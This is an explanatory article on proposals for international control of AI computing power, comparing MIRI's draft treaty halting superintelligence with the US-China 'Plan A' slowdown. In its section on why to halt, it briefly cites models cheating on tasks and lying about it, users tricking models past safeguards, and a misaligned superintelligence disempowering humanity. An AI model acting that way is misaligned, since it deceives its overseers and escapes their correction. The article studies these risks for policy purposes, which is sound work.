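# International control of AI research and computing power: the arguments for and against a global security regime

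## How computing power could be used to control AI development

Under international control of AI computing power, states would jointly govern the specialised chips used for advanced AI, and perhaps some related research. The aim is to keep any single company or government from building dangerously capable systems alone. Supporters fear a race in which each developer cuts corners because it expects its rivals to go ahead regardless. No such regime exists. Governments have so far acted mostly on their own, through export controls on chips and national rules for very large AI models, while researchers and advocacy groups have drafted far more ambitious plans.

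Chips get attention as a way to control AI because its other ingredients are so hard to contain. A finished AI model is a file of numbers that anyone with access can copy. The methods for making one spread through papers and through researchers who change jobs. Chips are physical objects that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, come from very few factories and use enormous amounts of electricity when run in large numbers.

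### Training, inference and the units of measurement

People in the field shorten "computing power" to compute. Its smallest unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication, and developers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP. Training creates or improves a model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) divides training into pretraining, in which the model learns patterns from text, and reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as a useful assistant. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or work from it.

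The same chips can usually both train and run AI models, which complicates any rule aimed at training alone. A data center that answers customers' questions today could be used to train a new model next month. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Training frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, has required fast-growing amounts of compute. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI hardware and training, estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It estimates that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), took about 5 × 10²⁶, the most of any known training run. An Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in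 training, and developers get perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a run of Grok 4's size would take some 40,000 years on one H100 and just under five months on 100,000 of them.

Recent disclosures suggest that the typical run is smaller. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and often far less. One commenter in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) guessed that Anthropic's largest models had used more. A fair round figure for a current frontier run is therefore 10²⁶ FLOP, though some runs are several times larger and others are much smaller. Any rule with a FLOP threshold has to account for the smaller runs.

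Chips differ in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, converts chip counts into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses published specifications and poorly measures capacity for some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year when compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

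In May, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) put the world total by this measure at around 20 million H100-equivalents. The stock had tripled during 2025, and the capacity of the chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, so the total is now much higher. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together that is less than a third of the world's stock, so an inspectorate that monitored only the best-known laboratories would miss most of the chips.

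### Why chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms

In February 2024, Sastry, Heim and colleagues set out what became the standard case for starting with chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by nineteen researchers from academia, civil society and industry. They argued that compute has four properties that the other inputs to AI lack or have to a lesser degree. Several of them worked at OpenAI, and Heim, Anderljung and colleagues told readers in a summary of the report, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, that it was healthy to be suspicious for that reason.

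Large clusters of chips are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculated that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling. The data centres that house such clusters can cover several football fields, need permits and grid connections, and mostly show up on satellite images. Epoch AI finds that the record size for a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Sastry and colleagues note, however, that an operator might put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and might one day spread a training run across many small sites. Locating a data centre also does not reveal what its chips are computing, so finding that out requires reporting or inspection.

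Whoever holds a chip can deny others access to it. Most AI developers rent computing power, and the company that owns the machines can disconnect them. A chip in use by one developer is also unavailable to others, whereas any number of people can use a published algorithm at once, and nobody can recall it. Sastry and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of restricting algorithms with the US government's failed attempts in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method. Restrictions on chips are imperfect too. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, yet Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is only about 3% of the world's stock, but it matches what xAI, a frontier developer, had at the time.

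Chips can also be counted, and their speed, memory and connections measured, but nobody has a good measure of how much a given researcher's talent adds. Sastry and colleagues also think privacy and the freedoms of thought and association rightly limit how far governments may control researchers. The ratings below are their judgments, not measurements.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
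|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of detection | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Ease of denying access | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Ease of measurement | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These proposals concentrate on how models are made and leave controls on their use for later, for the reasons given in the right-hand column. Running a single copy takes relatively little compute, so regulators could not find every copy of a model that had leaked or was open-weight (meaning its developer had published its parameters). A thief or a hostile state would ignore rules on use. Some harms can also spread far from the computer where they began. For example, a design for a new pathogen could spread if just one person obtained it and passed it on.

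### The supply chain

Concentrated supply, the last property in the table, strengthens the other three. The supply chain starts with ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon. ASML sells them to chip manufacturers, above all TSMC in Taiwan, which makes nearly all leading AI chips. TSMC combines the processors with high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive component that comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. It works from the designs of other companies, the largest of which is Nvidia. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, Nvidia designed about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the five biggest designers had shipped by late 2025, and its chips provide over 66% of the computing capacity in use.

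The chips then go mainly to cloud companies. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from such firms. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

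China has a partly separate supply chain. Huawei, which American export controls have cut off from TSMC, accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. Its site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

A rule that the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States enforced together would cover most new advanced chips outside China, but not the millions already installed. The supply chain could become less concentrated in these countries, but only slowly, because extreme ultraviolet machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

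### What a control regime could contain

Sastry and colleagues describe three uses of compute in AI governance: seeing who is building what, steering resources towards some projects and away from others, and enforcing rules. They discuss a range of mechanisms without endorsing any particular combination. An international regime that used these mechanisms might have five parts.

The regime would centre on limits on training. A compute cap sets a legal maximum on the computation used to train one model, or on the computing capacity one actor may hold. Existing laws have used similar thresholds for milder purposes. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) describe a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on models trained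 with more than 10²⁵. When they wrote, no model had reached the American threshold and three or four had crossed the European one.

Limits on AI development could also use measures other than FLOP. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Laboratories would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks in basing limits on loss, which leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

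A register of chips would provide a basis for enforcing the caps. It would record each advanced chip and its owner, ideally from the factory onwards, so that the loss of a thousand chips would be noticed. Inspectors would then compare the register with the actual chips. Verification, meaning the ways parties check one another, could include visits to data centres and reports from cloud companies on their largest customers. Some signs of how a cluster is being used are visible without access to the customer's data. Heim and colleagues note that clusters serving the public need constant internet traffic, while training clusters typically draw on data stored on site.

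Limits on research are the most contested part, and the 2024 report does not propose them. The case for them is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a cap on compute may become less effective each year. But limits on research would have to govern what people study and publish, where control is weakest and concerns about civil liberties are greatest.

A government can also penalize a company within its own country by fining it or cutting off its access to chips. Heim and colleagues would reserve preventive controls for harms too large for anyone to pay for afterwards. Between countries, enforcement depends on what the other parties are willing to do, such as stop chip deliveries or impose trade sanctions.

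Heim and colleagues, who argue for governing compute, also warn that intrusive measures risk "infringing on civil liberties, propping up the powerful, and entrenching authoritarian regimes." Monitoring gives more people access to private and commercial information, which any of them may leak. Because compute is so valuable, companies may try to capture a central regulator, and officials may abuse their position. The safeguards Heim and colleagues suggest include exempting small-scale computing, checking the identity only of customers who buy very large amounts of cloud compute, protecting whistleblowers and allowing courts to review decisions. Most of these depend on a working constitutional state. An international body would have to build its own equivalents and persuade governments that lack them at home to accept them.

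### Coordination and centralised control

The same five parts can support either coordination or centralised control. Under coordination, states keep their own developers, chips and laboratories, accept common limits, and let the others inspect enough of their operations to verify compliance. Arms control treaties generally work this way. Under centralised control, one body decides which systems anyone may build, or builds them itself. The joint AI "megaproject", one of the options Sastry and colleagues discuss, could be a form of centralised control if its members gave up their separate efforts.

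Heim and colleagues sketch a cryptographic "start switch" that several parties would hold together, similar to the locks on nuclear weapons. A risky training run could begin only if enough of the parties voted for it. States could still own their chips, but they could not use them for the largest runs without other parties' approval. An alliance of governments might also buy a large reserve of compute and adjust the pace of AI progress by releasing it more quickly or slowly.

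Under coordination, a government that disagrees with the others can leave and continue with its own chips and staff, which makes the agreement fragile. Centralised control is harder to break because a government that leaves may have few chips or staff left to continue with, but it also gives much more power to whoever runs it.

People hold roughly four views on whether to build such controls. Advocates of a halt want a treaty that stops work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, because they think nobody yet knows how to build it safely. Supporters of a verified slowdown, including the AI Futures Project in its Plan A of July 2026, want the United States and China to agree on a slower pace and check each other's compliance. A third group fears a global regime more than an AI race, because an authority strong enough to enforce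 such rules worldwide might become impossible to remove. A fourth group doubts that a global regime is necessary or workable, and would manage the dangers through national law, company safeguards and better defences.

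## The case for a treaty that halts advanced AI

Advocates of a halt believe that a superintelligence would endanger everyone, no matter who built it or where. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is the best-known source of this view and has drafted a treaty based on it. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the institute, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence made with anything like present techniques would lead to human extinction.

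### Why stop, and why everywhere

The argument begins with how developers make AI. They use an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what the model will pursue in an unfamiliar situation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, add that nobody can set a model's goals by editing the numbers. They point to faults that developers have tried and failed to remove: users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models sometimes cheat on tasks and lie about it. A superintelligence with faulty goals might disempower humanity to stop people from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else, and its developers would have no chance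 to try again.

These faults show that present methods are unreliable, but they are far from showing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues do not try to prove that it would. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, because governments already regulate nuclear power and other industries strictly to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Many experts put the risk at least that high. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. These opinions make the risk hard to dismiss, but they cannot settle how large it is, because they concern something that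 has never happened.

A country that stopped developing advanced AI alone would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both paused but everyone else continued, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. Each developer can therefore tell itself that pausing alone would change nothing.

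In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) gives one reason the AI race might be easier to end than the nuclear arms race. Nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over rivals, but a misaligned superintelligence, one with goals its makers did not intend, would kill its owner too. A government that believed this would have no motive to cheat on a treaty. But a government that expected its own scientists to avoid misalignment would expect to gain enormously from building a superintelligence, and the treaty would have to restrain it by other means.

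Advocates would halt AI development well before it becomes dangerous because they think nobody can tell where the danger begins. Developers can use small experiments to forecast how well a large model will predict text. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that such a forecast does not show whether the model will be able to do AI research or help make a weapon. The forecasts also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly. Tests can measure abilities directly, but only once the model exists. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake.

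The comparison explains why one might stop early, but not where to set the limit. MIRI proposes limiting training to 10²⁴ FLOP and admits that this too is a gamble.

### Who would decide

MIRI released its draft agreement in November 2025, and Scher and colleagues published it in July 2026 in the proceedings of the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Its first article forbids members to develop superintelligence or to allow work that brings it materially closer. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a system meets that definition, so the treaty would treat any unauthorised development beyond its numerical limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

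The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, initially as its only members, and both would have to agree to every decision. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work of tracking chips, reviewing training runs and ruling on research. Either government could veto the body's decisions. In an emergency the director-general could tighten the limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it. Taiwan, which makes most AI chips, could declare itself bound and accept inspections without signing, much as it does under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

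Other countries could join the agreement but could not vote on amending it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, sets the same limits on training but gives other countries much more say in decisions. Its council would have fifteen members, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected by all the parties, and would decide most matters by majority vote. That gives smaller states more reason to regard the rules as theirs, but the United States and China could each be outvoted on their own security, which neither is likely to accept.

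### The limits on training

Under the treaty, anyone could carry out a training run below 10²² FLOP without telling the authorities. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would first have to hand over its code, give the technical body supervised access to its data and estimate the computation it needed. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They would check that it used only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Training above 10²⁴ would be prohibited unless the technical body made an exception for a purpose such as medicine, self-driving cars or safety testing.

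A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP covers post-training, which is further training of a finished model. The draft counts any further training of a model built before the agreement as post-training. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had published the parameters of many of them. Governments could not stop people from running those models, but they could forbid large modifications.

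The training limit is far below the current frontier. Several open-weight models that were close to the frontier in 2025 exceed it, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. A current frontier training run uses about 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit. The institute estimates that a run at the limit would cost around a million dollars, which many universities and small companies could afford.

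To keep such runs visible, the draft would ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s working with 16-bit numbers at 40% of their peak speed do 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues more cautiously assume 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles about twice as fast, and 50% utilisation, and arrive at 7.3 days and two years.

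| | FLOP | 16 H100s, 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 16 H100s, 8-bit, 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring begins | 10²² | 18 days | 7 days |
| Limit on post-training | 10²³ | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| Limit on training | 10²⁴ | 5 years | 2 years |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 20 years | 8 years |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | 25 years | 10 years |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 100 years | 40 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2,500 years | 1,000 years |

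Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster would therefore need years of uninterrupted work to train a prohibited model from scratch. The rules protect less well against modifying existing models. The same cluster could exceed the post-training limit in ten weeks to six months, and the authorities would learn of it only through an informant or other intelligence.

The limits also weaken as methods improve. MIRI expected the agreement to take effect one or two years after publication. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, so after two years a training run at the limit would produce a model about as capable as one trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025. In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the computation needed to catch up with existing models may fall by a factor of as much as 60 each year.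 At that rate, a one-year delay would let a legal run match a 2025 model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the computation used to train GPT-4. The technical body would therefore have to revise the draft's initial limits.

### Gathering the chips

MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares the largest permitted private cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. The limit is sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any individuals own that many. A single rack of Nvidia's newer chips would exceed it. Owners could not avoid the limit by spreading chips across several rooms, because chips with a fast enough connection count as one cluster.

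Governments would not have to take ownership of the chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and keep running existing models for customers, monitored by inspectors and cameras. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their hardware to a monitored data centre and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. If inspectors could not determine what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch it off.

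The search for chips would start with the largest sites, which are easy to find and hold most of the computing power. Scher and colleagues propose placing inspectors at every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, above 1,000 by the tenth and above 100 by the hundredth. Governments would find these clusters through sales records, compulsory declarations, satellite images and electricity data. Clusters of 16 to 100 could take two years. The treaty text, however, gives members only 120 days to gather everything.

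The limit of 16 is a compromise. A lower limit would leave less room for secret training, but small clusters are hard to find, and Scher and colleagues expect even 16 to be difficult to enforce. In August 2025 Scher was still proposing eight H100s, and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* notes that 16 is twice what the book calls clearly safe.

Factories would also be monitored so that every new AI chip went straight to a declared site. Members could buy chips from one another, usually with approval, but would normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the agreement. This would give governments a reason to join, since members could keep using advanced chips and outsiders might be unable to buy them. The council could also cap yearly production to prevent a member from stockpiling chips and then leaving.

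### Research, enforcement and withdrawal

Because better methods would erode the limits on computation, the draft restricts research too. It covers four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- ways of training across scattered computers, or of evading the limits
- improvements in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

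The technical body would classify each restricted project as either banned or controlled, with controlled projects open to its scrutiny. Members could not fund, publish or teach banned research. Work on particular applications would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities. The draft lists medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks.

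When one member suspected another of cheating, the accused government would have five days to explain itself. The council could then send inspectors, and the member would have to admit them within 24 hours. If the council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, require the member to give up hardware or call for sanctions. If these measures failed, any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could sabotage the project electronically, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. Scher and colleagues call this a last resort. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and it could not use the threat as a pretext for taking territory or overthrowing a government. Other members would agree in advance not to retaliate.

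These rules would work better against small states than between the two founders. Because the council acts only by consensus, China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence services and on the threat of acting alone. The draft acknowledges this and provides for both countries to run independent verification efforts alongside the common one.

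A country could leave the treaty after a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It could still be attacked after leaving if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They consider stronger barriers to leaving, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft.

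### Introducing the agreement in stages

No government is currently willing to sign such a treaty, as its authors acknowledge. They outline a gradual route to it as an illustration, not a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. Both would also start tracking chips and fund research on verification. Next, they would add a secure line between senior officials, confidential yearly reports on the most consequential systems and advance notice of large training runs. After these steps, the two countries would negotiate binding limits and test the inspections, before bringing in other states and putting the full agreement into force.

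The early steps would be useful even if the later ones never happened, since governments would need a count of chips and working inspections for almost any agreement on AI. But MIRI wants the halt before AI becomes much more capable, and it notes that the START I nuclear treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation. If negotiations on AI took nearly as long, the technology would be very different by the time the limits came into force.

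### Two related proposals

Andrea Miotti helped write an earlier proposed treaty that would impose a global compute cap. Like MIRI's draft, it would prohibit AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also regulate those above 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold at which MIRI's monitoring begins. It is much stricter than MIRI's draft in one respect, because it covers the possession and use of systems above the cap as well as their development. Read literally, it would outlaw many models that people use every day, which MIRI's draft would leave in service.

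In other respects the compute cap treaty is looser. It does not ban research, and would deal with better algorithms by reviewing the cap at least once a year. Members would report their large concentrations of chips but would not have to move them, and would negotiate the details of inspections and an enforcement agency later. The treaty could take effect once two countries had ratified it, and a member could leave after six months without giving up any hardware. Governments would find these terms easier to accept, but they would have less assurance that others were complying.

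In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) focus on the mechanisms for a pause and leave the treaty terms to others. Their "Compute Pause Button" would make large training runs physically difficult as well as illegal. Chips might have a built-in limit on computation, or stop working unless an authority renewed their licence. A registry would track each chip from the factory to its user, and governments would add export controls and production quotas. The researchers take most of these mechanisms from earlier work at MIRI and concede that those requiring hardware changes are not ready. They also suggest that whenever a model matches earlier performance on a broad set of tests with less computation, regulators should lower the compute limit accordingly.

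Al Ramiah and colleagues would build much of the control into the chips. Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips could resist tampering by a government that possesses them, so they rely on inspectors until better chips exist.

### The costs, and why not pause later

The MIRI draft acknowledges that under the treaty the world would forgo the benefits of more capable AI, possibly for decades. The United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might expose commercial and military secrets, and AI companies and financial markets would suffer. Scher and colleagues also say that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that governments could abuse their new powers, though they think the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny. Because existing chips would survive, a country that broke the agreement might advance quickly. Destroying the chips would give other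 countries more time to respond, but it would also deprive everyone of the AI services they already have.

Scher and colleagues now argue against preparing for a halt but waiting until the danger is clearer, an approach that might seem better because a halt is so expensive. MIRI's earlier *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* had something in common with this approach. It favoured building the legal and technical means to stop AI development, which it called an "Off Switch", and using them "at some point in the future." The first of Scher and colleagues' three reasons against delay is that nobody may recognise the last safe moment until it has passed.

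Their second reason is that a treaty can be less intrusive if it comes before anyone trains a dangerous model. Until then, governments need only prevent new training and can let people run existing models freely. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments must also control inference, which means looking much more closely at what people do with AI. A model that could do AI research by itself would raise the same problem, because it might find methods efficient enough to get around limits on hardware. Scher and colleagues also expect a later agreement to be harder to verify, since there would be more chips to find and governments would have had time to build secret data centres.

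The second of the three reasons is the most persuasive because it does not depend on a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. It also limits how long the draft remains useful. In August 2025 the draft left existing models available, based on the judgment that running them did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. Models have improved greatly since then. Once running them speeds up AI research substantially, restricting only training will no longer achieve a halt, and the agreement will need the more intrusive controls that the draft was meant to avoid.

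Some researchers think a short pause would be enough, because AI systems could soon do much of the work of making their successors safe. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. They allow that even a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they would prepare for a longer one because governments could always end it early, whereas a short halt might expire before anyone found a solution.

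In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) argues on political grounds that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot." MIRI agrees on the urgency but thinks a crisis or near miss may be what persuades governments to act. If so, the treaty would have to be ready beforehand, and the world would have to be able to recover from the crisis.

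## The case for a verified slowdown led by the United States and China

Supporters of a verified slowdown share most of MIRI's fears about superintelligence, but they would let AI keep advancing at a pace that the United States and China set together. Plan A is the most complete version of this proposal. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in human extinction or permanent rule by a few people.

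Plan A is a year-by-year story that runs to 2040, with more than a dozen supplements on technical and economic details. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* introduces it as "a recommendation, not a prediction." Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the story, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the American government makes only good choices in it, while other governments follow their own interests and obstruct the United States when that benefits them.

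The authors expect that without a deal, somebody will build superintelligence in about 2030. In a July 2026 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo gives the end of 2028 as his median estimate for when AI will do all the work of AI research. The plan makes little sense to anyone who thinks superintelligence is decades away. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi, who takes the plan seriously without endorsing it, advises such people to oppose it and say why.

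### Finding the chips and moving them

The agreement has to work even if each government expects the other to cheat. The two countries would start with new chips. They would order the few factories that make them to ship only to licensed customers, and would post inspectors in those factories. According to Astral Codex Ten, American export controls already work somewhat like this, but China would take part in the audits.

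The two governments would also need to locate the chips already in use. Owners would declare the large data centres that hold most of them, and investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of Nvidia, TSMC and other suppliers. The paper estimates that each government could account for at least 98.5% of the other's chips this way.

Once both sides trusted the count, they would move the chips into licensed data centres, called "whitesites" in the proposal. Monitoring equipment there would show each government what the other's chips were doing, and visiting auditors would check the equipment for tampering. Engineers would need another year or two to prepare the equipment. 80,000 Hours reports an initial cost of less than ten billion dollars, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1% on the price of each new data centre.

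The missing 1.5% would still be a lot of hardware. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, ten times the total in May 2026. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a friendly critique of the plan by the researcher Tom Davidson, puts China's share before the deal at 8%, or 16 million H100-equivalents, and 1.5% of that is 240,000. The scenario's account of Chinese cheating allows for about twice as many, giving the secret project around 500,000. Even this may be too low. Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 was already 660,000 H100-equivalents, and smuggled chips are the least likely to appear in sales records.

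The legal projects would have about 100 million H100-equivalents for research, two hundred times as many as the secret one. When a reader asked why a cheater would need more than ten years to do what the leading companies could have done in about one, an author pointed to this gap in computing power. *Additional research for Plan A* says that many of its authors had different intuitions about secret projects and that they remain substantially uncertain, including about the exact figure.

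### A ceiling that rises

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would continue to train and sell models, but only inside the monitored data centres and only up to a ceiling on capability. The two governments would raise the ceiling together, at the same rate, and people everywhere could use the resulting models. Each country would supervise its own companies while the others monitored it, and there would be no world regulator.

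The scenario, as quoted in the critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, shows how this might work when governments disagree about a new training technique. American regulators find the technique frightening but Chinese regulators do not, so the president calls Xi Jinping. The two leaders bargain, threaten and shout, and Xi agrees to ban the technique if the United States does too. In general, countries would end up banning whatever a majority of them, weighted by bargaining power, considered unsafe.

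The essay's main complaint is that this reduces the deal to a transparency mechanism. A co-author of Plan A replied on LessWrong that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly accept a better design. Plan A's looser arrangement would be easier to agree on than the council and technical body in MIRI's draft, but it relies on presidents to settle technical questions one by one.

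A commenter under the announcement imagined how international control of AI research could fail. In the scenario, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a technique that seems to make its model smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, who are also handling complaints about biased models and a floating data centre that harms fish. By the time it contacts its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and America have copied the technique, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over a slightly better model. The commenter guessed that such a system could at most halve the pace of algorithmic progress, but had much more confidence in governments' ability to control physical objects such as chips and factories.

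Other countries would join later, with some input but no real power over decisions. In return for following the rules, they would get data centres on their territory, access to the models, a share of the wealth and far more computing power than they have now. According to Davidson, the shares change as follows:

| | Share of the world's compute before the deal | Share in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% |
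| China | 8% | 20% |
| Other countries | 12% | 45% |

### Publishing the research

MIRI's draft would forbid scientists to publish research that makes AI more capable, whereas Plan A would require companies to publish it. They would have to disclose how they design and train their models, what they do to make them safe, and what is happening in their research clusters. Customers' conversations would remain private, and companies would not publish the trained models.

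Kokotajlo argues that outside researchers could then check and improve the safety work, and rival governments could see whether a company was acting recklessly. The public could also find out which values a company was giving to an AI that millions of people consult. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a Planned Obsolescence essay supporting the idea, puts the case more simply in its subtitle: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that."

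Publication would also make research less profitable, because a company could not keep a discovery to itself. The paper describes this as an advantage. It argues that most progress should come from more computing power and as little as possible from better algorithms, because a secret project can copy an algorithm but could not obtain a hundred million chips. A group of governments, the Consortium, would decide which published methods were too dangerous to use.

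Publication probably would not discourage research very much. Scientists like to publish, and DeepMind and the early OpenAI had to let them do so to hire them. Romeo Dean, one of the authors, found this objection compelling when a podcast host raised it. According to a comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement, he said that regulation would have to be the main way of slowing algorithmic progress.

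Other readers objected that published methods might make existing open-weight models dangerous, and that nobody can take a discovery back once it is public. One proposed instead restricting advanced research to people with security clearances, with Chinese officials permanently present in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another reader replied that if both governments secretly held a very efficient algorithm, each could run it on hidden chips without the other finding out. An author added that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether a company's models were safe, though he was open to stricter rules if there were enough political support.

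The risk of mandatory publication depends largely on whether dangerous AI will continue to need enormous amounts of hardware. If it does, publishing an algorithm helps a secret project only a little. But if someone found a way to build superintelligence on a modest cluster, requiring them to publish it would be disastrous, because the Consortium could ban the method only in places it could inspect.

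### From the agreement to 2040

In the scenario, AI dominates the presidential election of 2028. The winner makes the agreement with China in 2029, and the monitoring is in place by 2030. Models then improve quickly until 2035, when the two governments halt development at roughly the level of the best human experts, and they restart it in 2040.

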